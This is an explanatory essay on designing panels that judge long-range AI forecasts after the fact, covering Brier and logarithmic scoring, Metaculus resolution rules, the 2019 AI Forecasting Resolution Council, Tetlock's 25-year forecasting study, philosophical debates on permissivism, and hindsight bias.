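# Panels that judge long-range AI forecasts in hindsight: how to design them

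## Why some AI forecasts need a panel of judges

A retrospective panel is a group of people appointed to judge a forecast after the fact. Most forecasts don't need one, because anyone can look up the answer once the date arrives. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often harder to judge. Their terms may be vague, the tests they refer to may fall out of use, and the date may be decades away. A panel is one remedy, though people have proposed panels more often than they have tried them.

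### Forecasting questions and the Brier score

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. The rules usually name an event or quantity, a deadline and a source of data. Forecasters reply with probabilities, and after the deadline whoever runs the question applies the rules and announces the official decision, called the resolution. On Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from the public, only administrators can resolve a question. They treat its criteria as something like a legal contract, because two careful readers who understand the text differently cannot both get a fair score.

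A yes-or-no question there can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Administrators declare a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question's wording does not cover them or an assumption behind it has failed. Forecasters get no score on ambiguous or annulled questions.

Forecasts are easy to check when a public count exists. Tamay (2019) asked how many AI papers would appear on the preprint server arXiv during 2019; forecasters' combined estimate was 27,400, and the actual count was 27,050. Short-range forecasts of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, are also easy to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared one-year forecasts for five benchmarks with the actual scores and found that the median forecasts were mostly close.

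The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), forecasters gave a 70% chance that somebody would train an AI with that much computation (about 6 × 10²³ operations) by the end of the year. The question resolved No, so the forecast scored (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Metaculus reports an average of 0.107 for its best combined forecast on questions that resolved in 2021.

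The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is due to chance and the forecaster can't change it, but the first term is zero when q equals p.

Luck can heavily affect a forecaster's score on a single question. A 70% forecast may have been sensible in January 2019 and still have received a squared-error score of 0.49 because the event didn't happen. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that testing a forecaster takes many questions because forecasts are probabilities, and they built a system that uses language models to write and resolve those questions. Automated resolution helps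 with events that happen often, but it does little for a development that happens at most once. In such cases, a panel might do better to judge whether the probability was sensible when the forecast was made than whether the event happened.

### Where ordinary resolution fails

Vague terms are the most familiar problem. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere (2023) reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work). Such differences in definition underlie the 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived. Quantities that sound exact can also be ambiguous. For example, a forecast of computing operations per dollar depends on the numerical precision of the operations and on whether multiplying and then adding counts as one operation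 or two.

Question writers can respond by choosing narrow, measurable stand-ins for a broad question, but then the answer depends on the stand-in. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (some of the others were not yet due). Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A reader could therefore have concluded from the tournament either that AI had moved faster than expected or that it had moved more slowly.

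Benchmarks and contests also don't last long. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018) was a forecasting question tied to one challenge, a test of whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Seventy-seven people forecast on it, and it resolved Ambiguous in December 2020. When a named source becomes defunct or obsolete, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent. That policy is sensible, but deciding what counts as equivalent requires judgement, and a twenty-year forecast may require several such decisions in a row.

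Long-range forecasting has a different problem, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve cleanly within a year or two may have little to do with the risks that worry policymakers, while questions that clearly matter can take decades to settle. In the meantime, a forecaster's record may mislead. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It would take fifty years on average to happen, and until then a forecaster who says 2% has a worse record than one who says 0%. Even after the catastrophe, the Brier score favours the accurate forecaster only slightly. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, the penalties add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1.00 for the one who said 0%.

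Some outcomes leave nobody to score the forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of structured argument in 2023 between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If the century passes safely, the 20% forecast receives a penalty of 0.04 and the 0.12% forecast receives almost none. If the catastrophe happens, the sceptics' penalty should be far larger, but there may be nobody left to apply it. Very good outcomes also distort incentives. Sempere points out that a prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth is worth little to people who now have that wealth.

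Karger and his co-authors propose reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without a later verdict. Organisers randomly split highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Feedback comes within days, even on a 25-year question. Organisers have to rule out collusion and lazy guessing, and two teams that share a mistake can score well for decades. Karger and his co-authors concede that the method measures agreement among forecasters without checking it against an objective truth. They treat the scores as imperfect proxies, to be trusted only where they help to predict things that can be checked. A panel that judges the forecasts later may be able to see what the forecasters missed.

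### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

The most direct attempt to create such a panel for AI was the AI Forecasting Resolution Council of 2019. *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Terraform and Goldhaber, presented the Council with two other tools, a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions about AI progress. The founders wanted researchers with technical knowledge to rule on four kinds of question that ordinary criteria handle badly.

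Counterfactual questions concern what somebody could have done. In the founders' example, a forecaster predicts in 2000 that by 2020 a program will be able to reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. By 2020, the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of chess and Go, would very plausibly have managed it. But if nobody had built a strong Othello program that way, the forecast would be wrong on a strict reading of the question. Forecasters who foresee this will try to guess which projects researchers will find worthwhile, although the question was meant to be about technical progress. The founders therefore asked whether, given 2020 technology and stated limits on resources, experts would be more than 95% confident that such an attempt would succeed.

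People still write questions of this sort, sometimes with only one judge. In *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, the author's fallback was to resolve to his or her own probability that such an AI could have done it, so traders were partly betting on one person's opinion.

Similarity questions arise when the benchmark changes. For example, OpenAI built a system called OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2. If researchers later train agents on a new version of the game, someone must decide whether the results are comparable. Definition-of-terms questions are about the meaning of a phrase in the criteria. For example, a panel may have to decide how much "hard-coded domain knowledge" a program can contain before it no longer counts as learning from first principles.

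Valuation questions ask for an assessment. For example, the founders suggested asking how plausible a particular AI safety research agenda would seem to a named evaluator in three years. Forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinion itself, so the choice of evaluators matters more than in the Othello case. The founders saw that forecasters might study the evaluators instead of the research, so they wanted evaluators chosen to make studying the research the easier way to forecast well.

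The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was to start with at least five members and possibly grow to twenty or more. Members would come from different organisations and technical fields and have at least the training of a doctoral student in AI. They would meet about once a quarter, spend an hour evaluating a batch of questions and two more settling the answers, and receive a symbolic fee. Members signed a public pledge to answer as best they could on a date fixed in advance. They decided yes-or-no questions by majority vote and did not have to give reasons. A small company, Parallel, ran the operation with a charitable grant and prepared the briefings. Its form required applicants to submit the exact wording that members would see, and forecasters were to know the same wording.

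At its launch, the Council directed readers to an online database of past verdicts and upcoming requests. Parallel had also intended to add verdicts to the dictionary as guidance for later cases. The dictionary's website, Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019), stopped at version 0.3.0. By about 2023, the *Long list of AI questions* was wording many of its entries for a "resolution council" and noting that this would help if a council were willing to do the work, which suggests that none was operating. It is unclear why the original Council lapsed. Sempere describes a general pattern of forecasting projects ending when their leader moves on, and a panel backed by one small company would have been vulnerable to that.

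Metaculus now uses a narrower version of the idea. It assigns Resolution Councils, each an individual or a group, to questions it thinks may rank in the top 1% for impact, and it may replace a member who is unavailable when the question is due to be resolved. These councils exist mainly to avoid ambiguous resolutions. On some subjects, a panel may not be able to do much more than that. The *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about how much extinction risk comes from a training run of a given size, and comments that a council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters it was judging.

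### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to grade

Long-range forecasts from the twentieth century have been hard to judge in hindsight. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, so that the grantmaker would know how far to rely on its own. He searched for systematic evaluations, collected old forecasting exercises that he might grade himself, and commissioned a follow-up study that aimed for at least 400 checkable long-range forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these sources.

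One obstacle to marking old forecasts was vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to mark. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is harder, because it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled it in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. A third forecast was that automation would advance to "high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might qualify, but under a stricter reading, perhaps no machine built that century would.

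Even precisely worded forecasts could be hard to judge. One forecast from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The commissioned researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Agencies stop measuring things or change how they measure them, and forecasters cannot easily foresee which data series will still exist.

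Even when a forecast was clearly right or wrong, there was often little to learn from it. The old forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a person who was right half the time was overconfident. The exercises rarely included a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show whether the questions were hard. Incentives for accuracy were weak, and Muehlhauser found no sign that the sponsors of even the most prominent studies had ever checked how accurate the forecasts were. Hardly any exercises were designed to show which methods helped, and it was unclear how well the results would apply to a grantmaker's forecasts.

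The best evidence came from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, whose experts had answered carefully written questions with horizons of up to 25 years. When he published in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts had come due. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), which Sempere cites, later reported a Brier score of 0.07 for experts looking 25 years ahead. Lower scores are better, but here too the score is hard to judge without a baseline. On events that happen 5% of the time, someone who says 5% to every question can expect a score just under 0.05.

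A panel could have resolved some of these forecasts. Judges can agree on a reasonable reading of "wide access" or choose between two censuses, but they cannot recover a probability that nobody wrote down. A baseline is also much harder to reconstruct forty years later than to record at the time. Much of a retrospective panel's work should therefore be done when the forecast is made.

### The choices a designer faces

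The designer must first decide whether the panel will judge if the event happened or what probability the evidence justified when the forecast was made. Judging the probability requires setting a cutoff date for evidence and collecting the documents that panel members may read. Reviewers of intelligence estimates and climate projections have used several methods to grade vague language and failed assumptions, and the designer needs to choose among these methods before drafting the criteria and instructions.

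The designer must also decide how long members should wait for the data to settle, as the economists who date American recessions do. Someone must choose whose definition of AGI binds the panel and how much of the test the parties should write down in advance. Long-running public wagers offer useful lessons on how much to write down. The panel also needs rules for who sits on it, who replaces a member who loses interest in year fifteen, who pays, and who hears complaints. Judges who read the same file may still disagree, so the designer needs a way to measure and reduce that disagreement. Disputed cases could also go to a vote of token-holders instead of appointed experts, as they do in some prediction markets.

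## Judging the outcome or judging the probability

A retrospective panel can decide whether, or when, the forecast event happened (an event verdict), or what probability the evidence justified when the forecaster made the forecast (a probability verdict). Suppose a forecaster said in 2026 that there was a 5% chance of an AI system disabling a national power grid by 2035, and a panel meets in 2036. For an event verdict, members must find out whether a grid failed and whether an AI system caused it. For a probability verdict, they must work out how likely such a failure would have seemed in 2026 to somebody who weighed the evidence well.

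These verdicts can conflict. If a grid did fail, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. But events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so the forecast may have been exactly right. Somebody who had said 90% would get an excellent score of 0.01. If the evidence justified only 40%, however, that forecast was overconfident, and a person who kept making such forecasts would score badly on other questions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) quotes a version of this complaint from 1607, an epigram in which people call a man wise because his bad advice happened to turn out well.

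### What each verdict measures

Let q be the justified probability and p the forecast. If events of this kind happen with frequency q, the earlier formula for the expected Brier score becomes (p − q)² + q(1 − q). A panel that knew q could score each forecast by (p − q)² alone, whereas a score based on the outcome also depends on luck.

The value of q depends on what the forecaster could know. Lerch and colleagues define a forecast as ideal, relative to a set of information, if it matches the probabilities of the outcomes given that information. In their simulated example, one forecaster knows a hidden quantity, while another knows nothing and states the long-run distribution. Their forecasts differ, but both are ideal given what each forecaster knows. A panel therefore has to say whose information it is assuming. An engineer inside an AI company and a reader of its press releases could justifiably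 have given quite different probabilities.

Consider two forecasters with the same information. A says 2%, B says 20%, and the justified probability is 10%.

| | A (2%) | B (20%) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 0.9604 | 0.6400 | +0.3204 |
| Score if it does not | 0.0004 | 0.0400 | −0.0396 |
| Expected score | 0.0964 | 0.1000 | −0.0036 |

A is better by 0.0036 on average, but the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of 0.108. Averaging over n independent questions divides that standard deviation by the square root of n, so the gap equals one standard error at about 900 questions. Even then, B would come out ahead about one time in six. The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed had 111 questions.

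On a single question, A will beat B nine times in ten, because the lower forecast wins whenever the event doesn't happen. If q were 12%, B would be the better forecaster, but A would still win 88% of the time. So a panel can learn very little from a single event verdict about which of them judged the evidence better.

A panel that knew q could rank the two forecasts at once, but it would need a precise estimate. A is closer to q whenever q is below 11%, the midpoint between the forecasts, so a panel that put q at 12% would rank them the wrong way round.

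An outcome can be treated as a very crude estimate of q that is always either 0% or 100%. This estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 30 percentage points when q is 10%. Suppose a panel's estimates also average out to q, with a standard deviation of 5 points and independent errors from question to question. About 25 of these estimates would then give as much confidence as 900 outcomes. Judging the probability can therefore greatly reduce the role of luck, but it can also introduce bias. A panel that consistently put q two points too high would prefer B however many questions it judged.

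The ranking also depends on the scoring rule, so a panel that knew q exactly would still need to settle on a rule before it could say who did better. The logarithmic score penalizes a confident miss much more heavily. Its penalty is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. With q at 10%, A's expected logarithmic penalty is 0.409 and B's is 0.362, so B is now the better forecaster. The ranking changes when q is about 8%, instead of 11%.

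### What outcomes showed after 25 years

Event verdicts are most informative when forecasters answer many similar questions. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts about things that change slowly, made in 1988 and 1997, against outcomes up to 25 years later. Forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of border changes and successful secessions.

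Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They finished the nuclear questions in only about an hour. They answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and 65% of all answers were zero because most of the events were unlikely.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicted no change. The other assigned every country a probability of change equal to the frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known beforehand. The Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts were as follows:

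| | Nuclear status | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which change occurred | 12% | 23% |
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Predict the actual frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did better than the non-specialists. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists. Specialists had no advantage on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on borders than on nuclear weapons.

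The sample was small, however, with only four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 who counted as nuclear specialists. The 12% in the table stands for five changes out of 42 questions, and all five came from three countries (Pakistan and North Korea in both years, India in one). The statistical test of the specialists' advantage treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, although the same three countries supplied every change. Tetlock and his co-authors present the study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that they chose questions forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right.

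The study can show that one group distinguished likely from unlikely nuclear powers better than another, but not what the probability of a particular event was. Tetlock and his co-authors point out that nobody will ever know whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years would have been about 28%, so the fact that no nuclear war happened does not rule out the 5% figure.

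### Whether the evidence fixes one probability

A probability verdict seems to require that there was one justified probability for the panel to find. Philosophers have debated a general version of this claim, called uniqueness. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defines uniqueness as the view that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, only one attitude is rational for a person with that evidence, whether that attitude is belief, suspended judgement or an exact degree of confidence. Permissivists deny uniqueness. They hold that evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response, so a single clear example would prove them right.

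The philosopher Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze, 2022) identifies the main premise of one of White's arguments as the objectivity of evidential support, which means that if a body of evidence makes it rational for one person to believe a hypothesis, it makes it rational for everyone. If the same evidence also cannot support both a hypothesis and its denial, then two people with the same evidence cannot rationally hold opposite beliefs. This conclusion is too weak to settle most disputes between forecasters. Two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 5% and 12%, for example, both think it unlikely, so their beliefs are not opposite. To show that at least one of them is irrational, a defender of uniqueness needs the further premise that evidence supports each proposition to an exact degree.

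Another argument for uniqueness is that a forecaster's choice of probability would otherwise be arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits both 5% and 30%, and a forecaster knows this. The evidence then gives her no reason to choose one number over the other, and she might as well toss a coin. But tossing a coin is not a rational way to form a belief, so the evidence cannot permit both numbers.

Schoenfield argues for permissivism from ordinary disagreement. Palaeontologists who have studied the same evidence disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is implausible that one side is irrational in every such dispute. She considers an objection, taken from Alvin Goldman, that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors, for example, hear the same testimony but bring different experiences to it. Schoenfield answers that what palaeontologists know about dinosaurs comes mostly from books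 and papers they can all read. If we counted every small difference in experience, such as knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, as relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher. Some rational disagreements must therefore have another source.

Goldman's point applies more strongly to AI than to dinosaurs, because employees of different companies see different unpublished results. Giving every panelist the same documents removes most of that difference within the panel, but the panel's evidence will still differ from the forecaster's.

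Schoenfield also argues that uniqueness requires too much precision. It implies that there is exactly one right degree of confidence that more than three hundred elephants exist, and an exact minimum number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. No known principle of reasoning produces such numbers, so a defender of uniqueness has to accept them without explanation. This is especially awkward for a panel, because the ranking of A and B depended on the difference between 10% and 12%.

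Kelly (2014) also rejects uniqueness in *Evidence Can Be Permissive*, a direct reply to White. Another argument for permissivism starts from William James's observation, explained by Horowitz in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, that rational belief has two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that pursuing one can interfere with the other. If there is more than one rational way to weigh these aims, one person may rationally draw a stronger conclusion than another from the same evidence. The argument probably has less force in a forecasting contest, where the scoring rule sets the penalty for each mistake.

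Schoenfield answers the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to epistemic standards. She describes a person's standards as a function that assigns each proposition a degree of confidence given any body of evidence, and that the person regards as a good guide to the truth. Two forecasters with different reasonable standards can reach 5% and 30% without choosing arbitrarily, because each expects her own standards to do better. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this reply fails. A critic could ask why a forecaster should trust the standards she happens to have. On the other side, *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments against extreme permissivism and concludes that they do not succeed.

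The debate over permissivism is unresolved, and a panel designer would be unwise to wait for an answer. Dogramaci, Horowitz and Schoenfield (2022) were still arguing about it among themselves in *Are You Now or Have You Ever Been an Impermissivist?* Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the disagreement is close to merely verbal.

On Schoenfield's account, evidence determines an answer once you fix the standards for weighing it, and a panel's written rules can fix some of those standards. The rules might tell members to start from the historical frequency of similar developments and explain any departure from it. The panel's q would then be the probability that those standards support. Forecasters should know the standards before they forecast. Otherwise, the panel might mark them down for using different but equally reasonable ones.

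### Giving a range or judging the reasoning

A panel can also return a range, such as 5% to 15%, which both defenders of uniqueness and permissivists could accept. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* notes that a defender of uniqueness can hold that the only rational attitude is an imprecise one that covers several more specific attitudes. A permissivist can say that every number in the range was reasonable. Permissivism does not imply that every possible number is reasonable, and the paper distinguishes cases in which evidence permits any attitude from cases in which it permits only some.

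A panel that gives a range can rank two forecasters only if the midpoint between their forecasts lies outside that range. The range from 5% to 15% contains the midpoint between A's and B's forecasts, 11%, so the panel can't rank them. That seems right if the evidence was that vague.

When two forecasts are further apart, a panel can choose between them with a less precise probability. In the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, the worried group's forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Under the Brier score, the ranking changes at the midpoint, just over 10%, so a panel that could defend a range of 0.5% to 8% would prefer the sceptics' forecast. Under the logarithmic score, the ranking changes at about 4%, which is inside that range, so the panel could not choose between them.

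Members who want to avoid offending anyone can make the range very wide. A verdict of "between 1% and 60%" would excuse nearly every forecaster. If members cannot defend a narrower range, it would be more honest to say they have no verdict.

A panel can judge how the forecaster reasoned instead of estimating q. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish forecasters who are right for sound reasons from those who are right because their errors cancelled out, and forecasters who are wrong despite sound reasons from those whose reasons were also wrong. They imagine two people in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survived, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reversed the two numbers. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both people get the same score, though each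 was badly wrong about a different half of the problem. A panel could also ask which of the two questions a forecaster should have been able to answer from the evidence available in 1997.

Judging the probability requires forecasters to write down their reasons at the time, and the panel to read the reasons of people who turned out to be wrong. Tetlock and his co-authors quote one forecaster who wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. They call this rationale prescient, but they could only know that from the outcome. Another forecaster may have argued just as carefully for the wrong countries.

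Panelists may disagree about the reasoning as well as the number. Philosophers are divided on whether two equally well-informed people who discover such a disagreement should revise their views. Jackson and LaFore report that David Christensen thinks they should, while Kelly thinks they need not. A panel can avoid taking sides by recording each member's estimate before and after discussion.

### Near-disasters, quiet centuries and extinction

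Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 15% chance of an AI-caused disaster by 2035, and in 2033 an engineer stops one with minutes to spare. The event verdict is that no disaster happened, and the forecast scores 0.0225. For a probability verdict, the panel has to judge what probability the evidence available in 2026 supported. The near-disaster is not part of that evidence because it came later, though it may lead members to look for a weakness that people could have noticed in 2026. They also have to resist hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were.

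Tetlock and his co-authors tried an approach between judging the outcome and judging the probability. In 2022 they consulted colleagues about which alternative histories of nuclear proliferation had been at least moderately plausible, and only an Iranian bomb qualified. They then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built one, and the specialists' advantage rose from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they assumed a wider arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the advantage fell to 0.36. The specialists' success on these questions therefore did not depend on how a few near misses turned out.

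A panel could extend this method by giving partial credit for a near miss. If members think the event had a chance w of happening, they can score the forecast as w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p². This equals (p − w)² + w(1 − w), the formula for the expected Brier score with w in place of q. Giving partial credit therefore amounts to giving a probability verdict, but w draws on what people learned afterwards, so it can differ from the probability a forecaster could reasonably have given.

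When a catastrophe did not occur, a panel can easily reach an event verdict but will find it hard to learn from. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and 11% within 25 years. Non-specialists said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, and the specialists had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If somebody had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. A probability verdict based on the evidence available in 1997 should be the same either way.

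Survival is weak evidence for the more optimistic forecaster. The sceptics gave a 99.88% probability to the century passing without an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and the worried group gave it 80%, a ratio of about 1.25. If the century does pass that way, a reader who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should end up only about 56% confident in the sceptics.

The opposite problem arises when people review forecasts only after something has gone wrong. Lerch and colleagues show that this rewards forecasters for always predicting calamity. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, they compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. The extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. But on the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Such reviews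 can have serious consequences. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The Supreme Court finally cleared the scientists in 2015.

Lerch and his co-authors show that selecting cases by the forecast avoids this distortion. For example, a panel could review every forecast below 5%, whether or not the event happened. Forecasters can also use scoring rules that give extreme events more weight from the start. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends this approach to single-number forecasts.

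Extinction reverses the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasts of it can be judged only if it doesn't happen. A forecaster who gave it probability p then receives a Brier score of p², where lower is better, so judging by the outcome rewards a forecast of 0%, whatever the true risk was. Tetlock and his co-authors recommend the logarithmic score for rare catastrophes, since it makes forecasters more reluctant to dismiss them. This may help with disasters that leave survivors, but for extinction the only logarithmic score anyone could receive is −ln(1 − p), which is also lowest at p = 0.

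Judging the probability works better here. A panel in 2101 could conclude that the evidence of 2026 had justified 10%, and a forecaster who expected this would have a reason to say 10%. But every panel will consist of survivors, who may find it hard to believe that the danger was real, and no outcome will ever show them that they were wrong. One remedy is to hold the review early, since the panel does not need to know the outcome. It could meet in 2036, when people will understand AI better but will not yet know how the century ends.

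### Agreeing on bets in advance

Tetlock and colleagues suggest another way to reduce arguments after the fact. They expected their own results to change few minds. "Radical sceptics", who think long-range forecasting is futile, could say the nuclear specialists were lucky. "Moderate meliorists", who think some things are predictable, could say rushed conditions caused the poor results on borders. Neither group had said beforehand what evidence would lead it to revise its view.

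They propose that the rival schools design studies together and bet their reputations on the results. Each side must first be able to state the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction. The two sides then agree on limits to the excuses they can make later, and each estimates how likely the possible results are. To avoid a biased choice of questions, they take turns nominating hard but fair ones.

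For example, sceptics might give a 10% chance that a study will find a substantial advantage for experts on forecasts of more than 25 years, while meliorists give it 50%. If the study finds one, the odds should shift towards the meliorists by a factor of five. If it does not, they should shift towards the sceptics by a factor of 1.8, since the sceptics gave that result 90% and the meliorists 50%. The same arithmetic would work for the two camps on AI risk if they could find events due in the next few years on which they disagree. They could then learn something about which camp is judging the probability of catastrophe better without first settling what probability the evidence justifies.

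People may still refuse to honour the bets. Tetlock and his co-authors propose that reviewers keep "Lakatosian scorecards", named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Reviewers would record how forcefully each side dismissed unwelcome results and whether its explanations led to new predictions that others could test. A side that backed out of its bet without offering a testable reason would get the lowest marks. The scorecards have not yet been shown to work, and reviewers would still have to use judgement, since one may see dogmatism where another sees a fair defence.

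## Reconstructing what could have been known at the time

Members of a panel that gives a probability verdict usually know what happened after the forecast, and experiments suggest that people find it very hard to set this knowledge aside. The panel therefore needs a fixed set of documents and data from the time of the forecast, called an evidence file, and preferably some members who have not heard the outcome.

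### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read short descriptions of real events, each with four possible outcomes. One event was a war between British and Gurkha troops that began in 1814. Some students read only the description, while others were also told that one of the outcomes had happened, which was often false. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had read only the description, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

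Fischhoff then told a new group to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The difference was still 9.2 points. A third group guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, which is close to what a panel has to do. The difference for that group was 8.7 points.

In the first experiment, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose that the event forecast by A (2%) and B (20%) in the previous section happened, and that its justified probability was 10%. Doubling the odds would raise the panel's estimate from 10% to 18%. The panel ranks B above A when its estimate is above 11%, so an ordinary amount of hindsight bias would make it prefer the wrong forecaster.

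Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. Someone who knows the outcome may therefore misjudge the documents in the file and also choose the wrong ones to include.

Repeat studies have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Mock trials, however, have produced large effects.

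In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford students heard half an hour of recorded testimony about a drawbridge. Employing a bridge operator through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24% wanted to hire the operator. A second group acted as jurors after a flood. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided, but 57.7% found the city liable for not hiring an operator.

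A third group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. Of these jurors, 56.0% held the city liable. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but a panel has little reason from this result to rely on a warning. The participants were also students who decided alone, and people may be readier to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. The Jury Expert, a publication about trial practice, describes a similar result from Hastie and colleagues (1999). In that study, 33% of people judging before an accident would have stopped a railway from operating, and 67% of people judging afterwards called the railway negligent.

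Kamin and Rachlinski note that in earlier studies, the instructions that reduced hindsight bias made people write down reasons why something else might have happened. A panel could require this, though no known technique removed the bias completely. Kamin and Rachlinski also suspect that some participants first decided whether the flood risk was above 10% and then picked a number to match. Panel members should therefore write down their own estimates before they see the forecasts they are ranking.

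### Hiding the outcome

The surest protection is to choose members who don't know what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split negligence trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear about the harm. But jurors would probably guess there had been an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial. A panel that met only after disasters could make the same guess.

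Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A judge who receives this question in 2025 and knows it has been settled can deduce that the answer is no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in a similar way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

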